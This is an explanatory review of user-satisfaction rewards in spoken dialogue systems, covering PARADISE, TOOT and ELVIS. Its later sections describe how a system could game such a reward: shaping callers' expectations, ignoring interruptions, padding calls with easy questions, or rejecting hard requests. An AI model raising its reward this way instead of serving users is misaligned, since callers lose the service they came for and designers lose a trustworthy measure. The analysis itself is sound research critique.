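# User satisfaction as the reward in spoken dialogue systems, from PARADISE onward

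## Spoken dialogue systems, rewards and two ways to raise a rating

A spoken dialogue system is a program that talks with a person to carry out a task, such as reading out email or giving train times over the telephone. Researchers built many of them in the 1990s and soon needed to tell good systems from bad ones. One obvious way was to ask the callers. From 1997 on, researchers modelled user satisfaction, meaning what users report in a rating or survey after a dialogue. Some also used the ratings, or a formula fitted to them, as the number that a system learns to raise.

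Using user satisfaction as the reward carries a risk, because a rating depends on the caller as well as on the call, and people adapt to the machines they talk to. A system that learns to raise ratings may do so by serving callers better or by changing them.

### The parts of a system

In *Learning to Speak to a Spoken Language System*, Levow analysed about sixty hours of telephone calls to a prototype that gave people access to their email, calendars, weather reports and stock quotes. In one call, the user said "go to message five eight six", and the system recognised it as "go to message fifty six".

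A sentence like this passes through several components. The speech recogniser turns sound into words, and the error arose there because its grammar covered "five hundred eighty six" but not the digit-by-digit form. The understanding component then turns the words into a request the program can act on, roughly "open message, number 56". Nothing in the request shows that the number is wrong. The dialogue manager picks the system's next action, and the output components put that action into words and synthesise the speech. Unless something intervenes, the caller hears the wrong message.

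A designer can intervene in the dialogue manager. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual options. The system can ask outright whether the caller wants message fifty-six, which takes an extra turn, or it can include the check in its next utterance, which is quicker but leaves the caller with more to correct if the number is wrong. Many recognisers attach a confidence score to their output, so a designer can reserve the outright question for doubtful cases. If confidence is too low even for that, the system says it did not understand and asks again, which is called a rejection.

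Designers face a similar choice over who leads. Under system initiative, the system asks for one item at a time and tells the user what they can say. Under mixed initiative, the user may also take the lead, and the call might open with "How can I help you?" An experienced caller can then give all the information in one sentence, but speech recognition becomes much harder.

### Learning what to say next

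The dialogue policy is the rule that determines the system's next action from the state of the conversation. Designers used to write a few policies by hand, build a system around each and try them on people. In the late 1990s several groups proposed learning the policy from recorded calls instead, using a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 1999) applied the model to TOOT, an AT&T system that gave Amtrak train times over the phone.

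The state is the information the system keeps track of. In one experiment, it consisted of six yes-or-no facts: whether TOOT had the arrival city, the departure city, the date, the hour, and morning or afternoon, and whether the caller had confirmed them all. An action is something the system can say or look up. When TOOT had only the arrival city, one sensible action was to ask for the departure city. A transition is the move to the next state, which depends partly on chance because the caller may answer clearly, mumble or say nothing.

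The reward is the number that training maximises. For TOOT, it came at the end of the dialogue, from a survey question about whether the caller would use the system again. The reward was +1 for "yes", 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". Every earlier turn had a reward of 0.

Put formally, the system at turn *t* is in state *s*ₜ and takes action *a*ₜ, and the next state follows with probability P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The "Markov" part is the assumption that the current state and action are enough to fix that probability, so that the rest of the history adds nothing. The value of a state under a policy π is the reward that the system can expect on average from there onwards:

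V^π(*s*) = E[ *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + … | *s*ₜ = *s* ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is the survey score at the end of the call, the value of a state is the average score of the callers who pass through it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that TOOT has all five travel details and can either ask the caller to confirm them or go straight to the timetable. Of 100 callers asked to confirm, 70 later say they would use it again, 20 say maybe and 10 say no, an average of 0.6. Of 100 who go straight to the timetable, the counts are 55, 20 and 25, an average of 0.3. The better policy in that state is therefore to confirm. The algorithm then works backwards, giving each earlier action the average value of the states that callers' answers lead to. When the probabilities are unknown, Q-learning estimates these values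 by trial and error. After every turn, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state.

Trial and error with real callers is slow, so many researchers trained their policies on a simulated user, a program that stands in for the caller. Some also moved to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the system assigns probabilities to what the user might want because it cannot be sure what the user said.

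None of these methods has access to why users gave their survey answers. They calculate with average scores, so they assign the same value to an action that leads to higher scores, whatever caused those scores.

### The user as environment and as judge

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the learner that responds to its actions. For a dialogue system, Singh and colleagues write, "the population of users defines the stochastic environment". They formally define the probability of each next step as the probability, across users, that both a particular response and a particular reward follow the system's action. In the TOOT trials, the people whose answers moved the dialogue from state to state also filled in the survey.

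A dialogue system's utterances can change the person who decides its score, which is not possible in most textbook cases. A chess program's moves, for example, change the board but not the rule that decides who has won.

The model also leaves out what callers carry over from one call to the next. Every dialogue begins in the same empty state, whether it is the caller's first or fiftieth. If a caller learned on Monday how to phrase a request, Tuesday's smoother call counts as evidence for whatever policy the system used on Tuesday.

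### Who decides what a good call is worth

The reward can also come from the system's designer instead of the survey. Levin and Pieraccini took this approach, and Schatzmann and colleagues place the pair's 1997 work among the earliest to treat dialogue as a Markov decision process. The designer lists the quantities that matter, such as the length of the dialogue, and decides how heavily each should count. The system then learns the policy with the best weighted total. For example, a designer who judges a completed flight booking to be worth 20 turns might subtract 1 point per turn and add 20 for a completed booking. A booking in 8 turns then scores 12, a booking in 15 turns scores 5, and a failed call of 8 turns scores −8.

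In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) wanted callers to settle that question. She considered three simple rewards and found a problem with each. Effort, counted in minutes or turns, means different things in different tasks. Task completion leaves out what callers go through. A system that makes them confirm every utterance may annoy them a good deal without completing more tasks. Satisfaction alone does not reflect that a system fails unless it helps the user complete a task. She instead took the reward from PARADISE, a method that uses callers' ratings to fit a formula predicting satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs (measured features that should be low, such as turns, repairs and timeouts).

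The source of the reward determines which changes in the user can raise it. If the designer sets a penalty for each turn, a caller who learns the system's commands will raise the reward because the calls get shorter, but a caller who merely becomes easier to please will not. Either change can raise a raw survey score. With a fitted formula, a caller's growing leniency no longer affects the reward once the researcher has fixed the weights, unless the caller reports one of the inputs.

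### How a rating can rise

A rating can go up because callers get more of what they called for, or because the callers have changed. Shaping the user means causing such a change in the user's speech, knowledge, expectations or standards of judgement.

Changes in how users speak are the easiest to observe. The caller who said "five eight six" might say "five hundred eighty six" next time, and the same recogniser would then get it right. Levow found this kind of adaptation across the field trial. Recognition errors for new users fell after their first hundred utterances, but the decrease was no longer significant when she excluded utterances with words or constructions outside the system's range. Most of the apparent improvement in recognition came from users dropping phrases that did not work.

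Knowledge consists of the caller's beliefs about what the system can do and how it works. Weather reports in the same prototype covered only major US cities, and some people asked about Canadian ones. A caller who learns of this limit stops asking. The log then contains fewer failures, but the caller still can't get a Canadian forecast.

Schatzmann and colleagues note that people who are used to answering one question after another may find an open "How can I help you?" irritating, because it gives no hint of what the system can handle. A sentence telling callers what to expect might remove the irritation without changing the service. In *User expectations and real experience on a multimodal interactive system*, Jokinen and Hurtig (2006) measured expectations in their own right, comparing what users of a route navigation system expected beforehand with what they then experienced.

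Changes in a caller's standards of judgement are harder to detect, because the caller may not notice them. Health researchers have studied such changes for decades as "response shift". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines this as an effect that occurs whenever a change in what a score is meant to measure does not fully explain a change in the score. In the paper's example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, learns what far worse pain is like, and rates the same back pain at 3. Similarly, a caller who gave a train-times service a 3 one week could plausibly give the same service a 4 the next, after struggling with a much worse system at the bank.

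A partial remedy is to ask participants at the end to rate their earlier selves again, so that both ratings rest on the same standard. Vanier and colleagues trace this method to a 1979 study in education, in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, yet called the course beneficial in interviews. The 1979 researchers suspected that the course had changed what people counted as dogmatic. The method depends on memory, and people who expect to have improved tend to remember their past as worse than it was.

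### Checking against the goal

Goodhart's law, from a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on monetary management, holds that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a more general version, in which optimising a proxy for a goal destroys the statistical relationship between the two. Ratings that track good service quite well in a survey nobody acts on may therefore track it less well once a system has learned to raise them.

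Shaping is not necessarily bad for the caller. A prompt that teaches someone to say "five hundred eighty six" changes how that person speaks and also gets them the right message. It raises the rating in both ways, and we cannot separate the two effects from the rating alone.

Objective task success can help because it measures whether the system delivered what the user's assigned or real goal required, which an evaluator checks against a record of that goal. Perceived task success, which is whether the user *says* the task was completed, is a weaker check, since someone who listens to message 56 without noticing the mistake will report a success. If objective success rises along with the rating, callers are getting more of what they came for, whatever else has happened to them. A rise in the rating alone may still reflect a real improvement, such as shorter or less tiresome calls, but a change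 in the callers is then a serious possible explanation.

Even objective success rates can mislead when people choose their own goals. If callers stop asking about Canadian weather because the system can't answer, they make only requests it can meet, and the success rate in the field also rises even though the system is no better. In a laboratory trial, the experimenter assigns and records the task, so a call still counts as a failure if the caller settles for an easier request.

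## PARADISE: predicting satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs

In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two spoken train-timetable agents. Agent A asked a separate question to confirm what it had heard. If it mistook "Torino" for "Trento", it asked "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" Agent B put the check inside its next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" Agent A completed more transactions and needed fewer repairs, but its dialogues were about twice as long. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, pointed out that Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether A's higher success or B's speed mattered more.

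The four authors, all at AT&T Labs, proposed settling such questions with users' ratings. People carry out set tasks with a system and rate their satisfaction. A regression then finds the weights for task success and each dialogue cost that make their weighted sum, the performance function, match the ratings as closely as possible. As far as the authors knew, nobody had used satisfaction to set such weights before.

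### Task success as kappa

The evaluator begins by listing the information that the user and the system have to exchange. For a very small train timetable, the list has four attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Correct values for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Milano |
| Part of day | morning, evening | evening |
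| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | 8 pm |

The user supplies the first three values and needs to learn the fourth. After the call, the evaluator compares the values the two sides exchanged with the correct ones. A long dialogue with Agent A and a short one with Agent B get the same success score if both end with all four values correct. Earlier evaluators often compared a system's replies with a list of reference answers, which tied the comparison to one way of conducting the dialogue.

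The score itself is the kappa coefficient:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that agree with the correct ones, and P(E) is the proportion that would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures, based roughly on Danieli and Gerbino's results. Each agent handles 100 dialogues with four values each, or 400 values in total. Agent A gets 318 right, which makes P(A) 0.795, and Agent B gets 236 right, which makes it 0.59. To estimate chance agreement, the evaluator squares each possible value's share of the 400 correct values and adds up the results. That gives 0.079 for both agents, because their users had the same tasks. Agent A's kappa is therefore (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777, and Agent B's is 0.555.

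The correction for chance is meant to make tasks of different difficulty comparable, since a lucky guess is less likely when there are more possible values. Calculating kappa over all four attributes together weakens the correction, because someone guessing a departure city would choose among four cities, not all fourteen values in the table. Walker et al. acknowledge in a footnote that this can inflate kappa. When they calculate it for departure cities alone, chance agreement rises to 0.265 and Agent A's kappa is 0.70.

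Kappa also gives all correct answers the same score. The authors concede that a caller who gets a slow local train scores the same as one who gets an express. Walker, Litman and colleagues noted another problem in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, a companion paper from the same year: in field studies, where tasks aren't assigned, someone has to judge whether the user accomplished the task.

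### Costs on a common scale

Mistakes that the user corrects during the call do not affect kappa. They count as dialogue costs in the formula, along with efficiency measures such as the number of utterances or the time taken.

The sample dialogue with Agent A takes 23 utterances, and 10 of them count as repair, including a question and answer confirming Milano, which the agent had already understood correctly. The dialogue with Agent B takes 10 utterances. Its only repair is the caller's "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening", which counts as half a repair utterance because it also supplies the part of day.

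Kappa, seconds and utterances are on different scales, so the evaluator converts each measure to a Z score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

In the invented data, the average dialogue has 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation is 18.9. A dialogue of 23 utterances therefore has a Z score of −0.83. The performance function puts the pieces together:

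Performance = α N(κ) − (w₁ N(c₁) + w₂ N(c₂) + …)

Here the *c*'s are the costs, and α and the *w*'s are the weights. Because every measure is now in standard deviations, a larger weight means a larger contribution to predicted satisfaction.

### A worked example, in which the less successful agent wins

To find the weights, Walker and colleagues invent sixteen users, eight for each agent, who give satisfaction ratings from 1 to 6. The averages are as follows.

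| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |

(The kappas are higher than before because these sixteen dialogues are only a subset of the data.)

The first regression uses kappa, total utterances and repair utterances. Only kappa and repairs turn out to be significant. The total adds little, partly because it rises and falls almost in step with repairs, with a correlation of 0.91. The authors drop it and run the regression again:

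Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

This formula accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction, meaning the share of the differences between users' ratings that it reproduces.

Agent A's average kappa is about 0.24 standard deviations above the overall mean, which adds 0.10 to its score. Its repairs are about 0.69 standard deviations above the mean, which subtracts 0.54, so its mean performance is −0.44. Agent B's figures are equal in size but opposite in sign, so its mean performance is 0.44. The difference is significant only at p < .07, and the PARADISE paper describes it as a trend that would probably become significant with more users.

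Agent B scores higher although it succeeds less often. In the original units, ten fewer repair utterances raise the score by as much as an increase of about 0.55 in kappa, which is more than half the distance between chance and perfect success.

This result follows from the ratings, because the regression reproduces the preferences of the invented users, who disliked repairs more than wrong answers. If we convert the performance scores back to the six-point scale, we get predicted ratings of about 1.9 for Agent A and 3.6 for Agent B, close to the actual averages. Real callers might well have the same preferences when they fill in a survey straight after the call, since someone given the wrong departure time may not find out until they reach the station.

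The example uses invented users, so it is not evidence about real train passengers. Danieli and Gerbino found fewer repairs with Agent A than with Agent B, but the invented users needed nearly three times as many with A.

The authors also apply the formula to parts of a dialogue. For the exchanges in which each agent corrects the departure city, predicted performance is −0.28 for Agent A's method and 0.45 for Agent B's, although B is again the less accurate of the two. They conclude that an agent that can use either method should use B's. They are now using the formula to choose what the system should do, as well as to summarize what users liked. This assumes that weights fitted to whole dialogues also hold for single exchanges, which the authors say researchers should test.

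### Fits to real systems

A year later, the same researchers applied the method to two working systems in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998). ELVIS read people their email over the phone, and TOOT was the train-timetable system from the previous section. Users called from their offices with set tasks, such as finding the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim. Afterwards they filled in a web form with the information they had obtained, said whether they thought they had completed the task, and answered a satisfaction survey. The researchers added up the survey answers to get one score per dialogue.

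For ELVIS, three measures predicted satisfaction: whether users thought they had completed the task, how accurately the system had recognised the content of their speech, and how long the call took. Recognition accuracy had the largest weight. For TOOT, the number of times users interrupted the system replaced call length as a predictor. The combined data gave the same three predictors as ELVIS, with recognition accuracy still the most important.

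Walker and colleagues had not expected efficiency to play such a small role, because many researchers had assumed that users cared a great deal about speed. They suggest that people judge elapsed time poorly but notice the confusion after a misunderstanding and the requests to repeat themselves.

Kappa did not appear in any of the three formulas. Users' belief that they had completed the task sometimes differed from kappa, and it predicted their satisfaction better than kappa did. This is unsurprising, since people can only be pleased or annoyed about what they know. But without kappa, the formulas don't measure whether users achieved the assigned goal.

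The largest test of PARADISE came from the Communicator programme, in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded several groups to build more conversational systems. Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied PARADISE to 662 dialogues collected in June 2000. The standard measures from the log files explained 37% of the variance in satisfaction. Measures based on dialogue act tagging, which labels utterances by their function in the dialogue, explained another 5 percentage points.

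The 37% of variance explained here is far below the 92% in the invented example. The typical error in predicting one user's rating is still about 79% as large as it would be if we predicted the average for everybody. This matters less when comparing systems over hundreds of calls, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But a learning system could come to depend on errors that all point the same way. For example, if callers dislike a kind of prompt that none of the logged measures capture, the formula won't penalize the system for using it.

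In *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002), one of the Communicator teams complained that scores for whole dialogues did not help designers find where a system needed work. The team instead had untrained raters judge the system's responses turn by turn, an approach that later researchers developed with expert raters.

### Scores that rise as users learn

Several of the measures in the fitted formulas depend on the user as much as on the system. In ELVIS, for example, Walker and colleagues compared a version that told users what they could say with a mixed-initiative version that greeted them and waited. The first version scored higher overall because the mixed-initiative version was harder to learn and recognised users' speech less accurately. However, the mixed-initiative version's score rose over successive tasks, as Walker and colleagues had predicted,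 and they attributed the rise to users' growing expertise.

The researchers reported that the score rose because users had changed, but they did not treat this as a flaw in the measure. It is reasonable to value a system that rewards practice when the system is an email reader that people might use every day. It is less clear whether those users also found the right information more often, because the researchers reported the increase for the combined score and not for kappa.

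They also saw that a designer could bring about such changes on purpose. Their formula predicted that better recognition would raise satisfaction, but they had no better recogniser to install, so they proposed changing the dialogue. The system could switch to more directive questions when recognition was going badly. They also cited Boyce and Gorin's suggestion that rewording the request to repeat something could lead users to give answers that the recogniser was less likely to get wrong. The recognition score would then go up because people were speaking differently. Callers would probably benefit too, but the higher score would raise predicted satisfaction whether or not they ended up with the right message.

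The same effect could influence the survey answers. One question, which the authors labelled "User Expertise", was "did you know what you could say at each point of the dialogue?" Another asked whether ELVIS had worked the way the user expected. Even if the system has not changed, users may answer the first question more favourably because they have learned the commands, and the second because they have learned to expect less. The authors worded each question to refer to the current conversation, hoping to get a separate judgement of each call, but users could still judge the third call by what they had learned in the first two.

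### Criticism of the regression

In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) examined the statistics behind PARADISE and tried the method on a telephone weather service they were developing at the University of Ljubljana.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič's first concern is that researchers may put measures into the regression that are too closely related. If two costs correlate above about 0.7, small chance variations in the data can shift much of the weight from one to the other. The total number of utterances and the number of repairs in the 1997 example are such a pair. Walker and her colleagues removed one of them after the first regression, so the criticism does not undermine their example, but Hajdinjak and Mihelič want researchers to check for such pairs beforehand. In both of their own experiments, for example, they found an unexpected correlation of 0.7 between the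 number of turns in which users failed to respond and the number of help messages.

They also object that the earlier papers mention converting the predictors to Z scores but not the satisfaction ratings. This is more a gap in the instructions than a fault in the method. The conversion is necessary, since the sixteen invented users' data give the worked example's weights of 0.40 and 0.78 only if satisfaction is converted too. Anyone who wants a predicted rating must then convert the result back to the original scale.

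The survey is a more serious problem. Hone and Graham argued in 2000 that its questions were based on neither theory nor sound empirical work, and that adding up the answers made sense only if all the questions measured the same thing. That seems unlikely, because the questions cover the clarity of the synthetic voice, the pace of the conversation, the user's knowledge of the commands and the likelihood of using the system again. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend adding up only the answers that concern the part of the system under study.

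Some answers are barely predictable from the dialogue. In one of their experiments, the regression explained less than 10% of the variance in whether users thought they would use the system regularly. Singh and colleagues used a similar question as the reward for TOOT.

Another difficulty is that recognition accuracy dominates many published formulas. Hajdinjak and Mihelič list Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), *Towards Developing General Models of Usability with PARADISE*, among the papers that report it as an exceptional predictor. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suspect that recognition errors affect users so strongly that the regression no longer shows the dialogue manager's influence. To get around this, they had a hidden human interpret what callers said. The human also decided what the system would say next in the first experiment, with 76 users, but their new dialogue manager did this in the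 second, with 68 users.

The two experiments produced these formulas for overall satisfaction:

- **Human choosing the replies:** −0.69 N(replies that no data were available) − 0.16 N(replies directing the user to available data)
- **Dialogue manager choosing the replies:** −0.30 N(share of turns spent checking earlier information) + 0.18 N(κ) − 0.23 N(elapsed time)

The two formulas have no predictor in common, although the service, the survey and the kind of task were the same. The first explains 58% of the variance and the second 26%, after the researchers removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers. Before the removal, they explained 44% and 18%.

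Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the formulas differ because the human and the program conducted the dialogues differently. They consider it unlikely that the formulas differ just because users interpreted the questions differently, but they still call for more research into why fitted formulas vary.

A user's knowledge can also raise the score that the first formula predicts. The formula puts by far its largest weight on replies that no data were available, and callers hear fewer of these once they learn what not to ask for, such as Canadian weather in Levow's prototype.

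Because the function adds its terms, a smooth call that fails completely can score higher than a successful call with many repairs. In the invented example, a call with no repairs and a kappa of 0, meaning that the user learned nothing beyond chance, would score about 0.32. A call with a perfect kappa and 27 repair utterances, Agent A's average, would score about −0.25. Walker and her colleagues chose addition because success and costs appeared to contribute independently to satisfaction, but they wrote that researchers could add interaction terms if later data showed otherwise. One such term might give a system credit for avoiding repairs only to the extent that the user got the right answer.

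### Doing without the ratings

A fitted formula is attractive partly because surveys are inconvenient to run. Once the weights are known, Walker and colleagues write, "user satisfaction ratings no longer need to be collected". The evaluator can predict them from the measured features of each dialogue.

The ELVIS formula could not have been computed from logs alone, because users had to report whether they had completed the task and researchers scored recognition accuracy by hand. The larger difficulty is that only user ratings can show when the formula has stopped predicting satisfaction. A company might fit the weights in January and then stop collecting ratings. By December, its regular callers may know all the commands and be impatient with explanations they welcomed at first, but the formula would still weight those explanations as it did in January.

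The PARADISE paper advises researchers to be "cautious about generalizing a derived performance function to other agents or tasks", and to repeat the fitting across many systems to find out which factors generalize. The two weather experiments support this caution, since replacing the human with a dialogue manager was enough to change every predictor.

Their warning covers other agents and tasks, but not the same users at a later date. It does apply to their own 1998 proposal to give the formula to a system as feedback so that it could learn what to say. A system that learns a new policy is in effect a different agent from the one whose users supplied the ratings. Researchers would have to survey the new system's users to find out whether the old weights still predict satisfaction.

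## ELVIS: the satisfaction formula used as a reward

In an experiment published in 2000, Walker fitted a PARADISE performance function to callers' ratings of ELVIS, the telephone email reader, and used its output as the reward from which ELVIS learned a dialogue policy. New callers who used the learned policy were more satisfied than the earlier callers. But the recognition score, which had the largest weight in the function, was no higher, so it is hard to tell what the learning achieved.

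### Three decisions

ELVIS learned which option to choose in three situations. In every other situation, its response was fixed, including when it offered help, when the caller fell silent and when it rejected an utterance.

| Situation | Options |
|---|---|
| Start of the call | *System initiative* or *mixed initiative* |
| Several messages match a request | *Read-First*: list them and start reading the first. *Read-Summary-Only*: just list them. *Read-Choice-Prompt*: list them and tell the caller what to say to hear each one |
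| The caller wants a summary | *Summarize-Both*: give senders and subjects. *Summarize-System*: give one or the other, depending on the folder. *Summarize-Choice-Prompt*: ask the caller which to give |

Under system initiative, ELVIS opened with "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options". To hear a message from Kim about a meeting, the caller said "Read", "Sender", "Kim" and "Next". Under mixed initiative, ELVIS said only that it had the caller's mail. The caller could then get the same message by saying "Read me my messages from Kim" and "Next". This was quicker, but callers had to know or guess that ELVIS would accept such a sentence.

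To learn a policy, Walker described each point in a call by four facts: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, which initiative it was using, how many of the caller's tasks were complete, and whether the caller wanted to read messages or hear a summary. This gave 18 states, with one choice between two options and twelve choices among three, so there were 2 × 3¹² = 1,062,882 possible policies.

### From survey answers to a reward

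Walker collected 219 training calls from 73 people, who each called three times. ELVIS picked its options at random so that the data would cover all of them. Each call involved two tasks, such as finding the phone number in a message from a colleague called Lee. Afterwards the callers answered nine survey questions, and Walker converted each answer to a score from 1 to 5 and added up the scores. (She gives the possible range as 8 to 40, although nine such scores would run from 9 to 45.)

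The regression produced this formula:

Performance = 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection%

- **Comp** is perceived task success. It is 1 if the caller reported completing the task and 0 otherwise.
- **MRS**, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the caller's meaning ELVIS understood. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, so it scores 0.5 if ELVIS understands only "Read". Walker averaged these scores over the call and combined the average with the number of rejections, but she does not give the exact calculation.
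- **BargeIn%** is the number of times the caller interrupted ELVIS, divided by the number of utterances in the dialogue.
- **Rejection%** is the number of rejections, divided in the same way.

As in PARADISE, each measure is in standard deviations. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction. Walker also repeatedly fitted it to 90% of the calls and tested it on the rest, where it did about as well. She concluded that it would generalise to new ELVIS dialogues. But the test calls came from the same randomly varying system, and mostly from the same people, so the check doesn't show whether the formula still predicts satisfaction once ELVIS follows a policy that maximises the formula's output.

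Walker also had data on objective task success, but she chose perceived success because it had predicted satisfaction better in earlier results. That is a good reason when the aim is to predict ratings, but a weaker one when choosing a reward. About 85% of callers said they had completed the task, so Comp has a standard deviation of about 0.36. Comp is divided by this standard deviation and given a weight of 0.27, so changing one caller's answer from "no" to "yes" raises the reward by about 0.76, even if the caller has written down the wrong meeting room.

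### Passing the score back through the call

Like TOOT, ELVIS received its reward only at the end of a call. Walker passed it back to earlier choices with a form of Q-learning that first estimates from the logs how often each choice led to each next state. The value of taking action *a* in state *S*ᵢ is

U(*a*, *S*ᵢ) = R(*a*, *S*ᵢ) + Σⱼ M(*a*, *i*, *j*) × max U(*a*′, *S*ⱼ)

R is the immediate reward, which is always 0 here. M is the proportion of times that the action led from state *i* to state *j*. The last term is the value of the best action *a*′ in state *j*.

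Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of callers who hear the system-initiative opening then ask for messages and 30% ask for a summary. If the best reading option gives an average reward of 0.30 and the best summary option gives 0.10, the opening has a value of 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24. If the same calculation gives −0.16 for mixed initiative, ELVIS should open with system initiative. The program repeats the calculation for all states until the values barely change.

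The state has to include the initiative, because if both kinds of call led into the same later states, both openings would get the same value and ELVIS could not learn which was better.

### What ELVIS learned

ELVIS learned to use system initiative and Read-First. For summaries, it learned to use Summarize-Both at the start of a call and Summarize-System later. Walker tested a version that used Summarize-System throughout, because outside an experiment the number of tasks a caller had completed would not be available to ELVIS. She acknowledges that this version may not have been the best policy.

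Six people who had never used ELVIS then made 18 test calls with the same tasks. Walker reports these averages:

| | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | All training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Comp | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| MRS | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rejection% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| BargeIn% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
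| Interruptions per call | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Seconds | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |

Satisfaction was 4.2 points higher in the test than in training, a statistically significant difference (p = .047).

This is weak evidence that the learned policy was better. The 18 calls came from only six people, so one or two generous raters could account for much of the difference. The comparison also favours the learned policy, because the training average includes calls in which ELVIS chose its options at random. A designer could have avoided the worst of these without any learning by following the existing advice to use system initiative with unreliable recognisers. The difference shrinks to 2.8 points when the comparison is limited to training calls that used system initiative, and Walker does not report whether that is significant. She presents the experiment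 as a feasibility test and notes that a conventional experiment could have compared so few strategies directly.

The formula accounts for little of the increase. Comp rose from 0.85 to 0.94, about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a weight of 0.27, this adds about 0.07 standard deviations to predicted satisfaction. That is at most about one point, because the standard deviation on a scale from 8 to 40 can't be more than 16 points. The other terms add nothing, because MRS was slightly lower than in training, the rejection rate was the same, and callers interrupted more often, which lowers predicted satisfaction. So at least three of the 4.2 points must have come from something ELVIS was not learning to improve, or from differences between the two groups of callers.

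The table is also inconsistent, because the overall barge-in rate in training, 0.18, can't be an average of 0.08 and 0.09. The counts suggest that Walker divided by different totals. Dividing interruptions by all turns in the call gives roughly 0.08 and 0.09, while dividing by the caller's turns alone gives roughly 0.18 and 0.30. If Walker did this, the overall and test figures are comparable with each other but not with the first two columns. The raw counts, which avoid this problem, show that test callers interrupted about twice as often as training callers. Read-First may be part of the reason, because it starts reading a message that the caller may not want.

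### Raising the reward without serving the caller

The regression weights describe how satisfaction varied with other measures while ELVIS chose its options at random. A learning system uses them as if changing a measure would change satisfaction in proportion to its weight, which may not be true.

For example, callers who interrupted a lot tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because ELVIS was reading them something they didn't want to hear. If ELVIS could ignore interruptions, BargeIn% would fall to zero and the reward would rise, but callers would have to listen to every unwanted message. Walker says that Read-First is little trouble for callers because they can interrupt it.

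MRS has a similar weakness, because it is an average over utterances and callers use more utterances for the same request under system initiative. If the recogniser fails to recognise the name "Kim", a mixed-initiative caller who says "Read my messages from Kim" scores 0.5. A system-initiative caller who says "Read", "Sender" and "Kim" scores 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. Neither caller has heard the message, but the second call scores higher because it included two easy questions. A system with more freedom could add dozens of easy questions without being penalised for the extra time, because the formula has no term for the length of the call.

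The positive weight on rejections is surprising, since users dislike being told that the system didn't understand them. In the training data, mixed-initiative calls had twice the rejection rate and lower satisfaction. MRS probably already takes rejections into account, in which case the weight on Rejection% measures the effect of more rejections when MRS stays the same.

The weight on rejections could be positive because, if a rejected utterance counts as zero in the MRS, more rejections at a given MRS mean fewer wrong guesses. For example, suppose the recogniser fails on 4 of 20 utterances in each of two calls. In the first, ELVIS rejects all four and asks again. In the second, it acts on four wrong guesses and reads out the wrong messages. Both calls have an MRS of 0.8, but callers would probably prefer the first. Fromer (1998), in *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue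 System*, an MIT master's thesis on ELVIS, suggests another possibility, that rejections worked like help messages because ELVIS often followed "I didn't understand you" with a list of options.

Either explanation would make the weight reasonable for predicting ratings, but using it in a reward would favor more rejections. If ELVIS could set its own confidence threshold, it could raise the reward by replacing wrong guesses with rejections, which would help callers up to a point. But it could also raise the reward by asking easy questions to keep MRS high while rejecting more of the difficult requests. Callers would then spend longer on the phone and repeat themselves more often.

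Walker's ELVIS could not do this. She had fixed the confidence threshold and the rejection prompts in advance, so the system could choose only among the options in the three situations, all of which she had designed to be usable. It also learned offline, from completed calls, so it could not try a tactic and repeat it when the reward rose. These limits came from its design and would not protect a later system that used the same formula with more freedom.

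The formula also leaves 61% of the variance in satisfaction unexplained. Some of this variance reflects differences between people that no policy could affect. The rest may include the effects of things ELVIS controlled, such as how tedious its questions were. Walker mentions this tedium as a reason callers might dislike system initiative.

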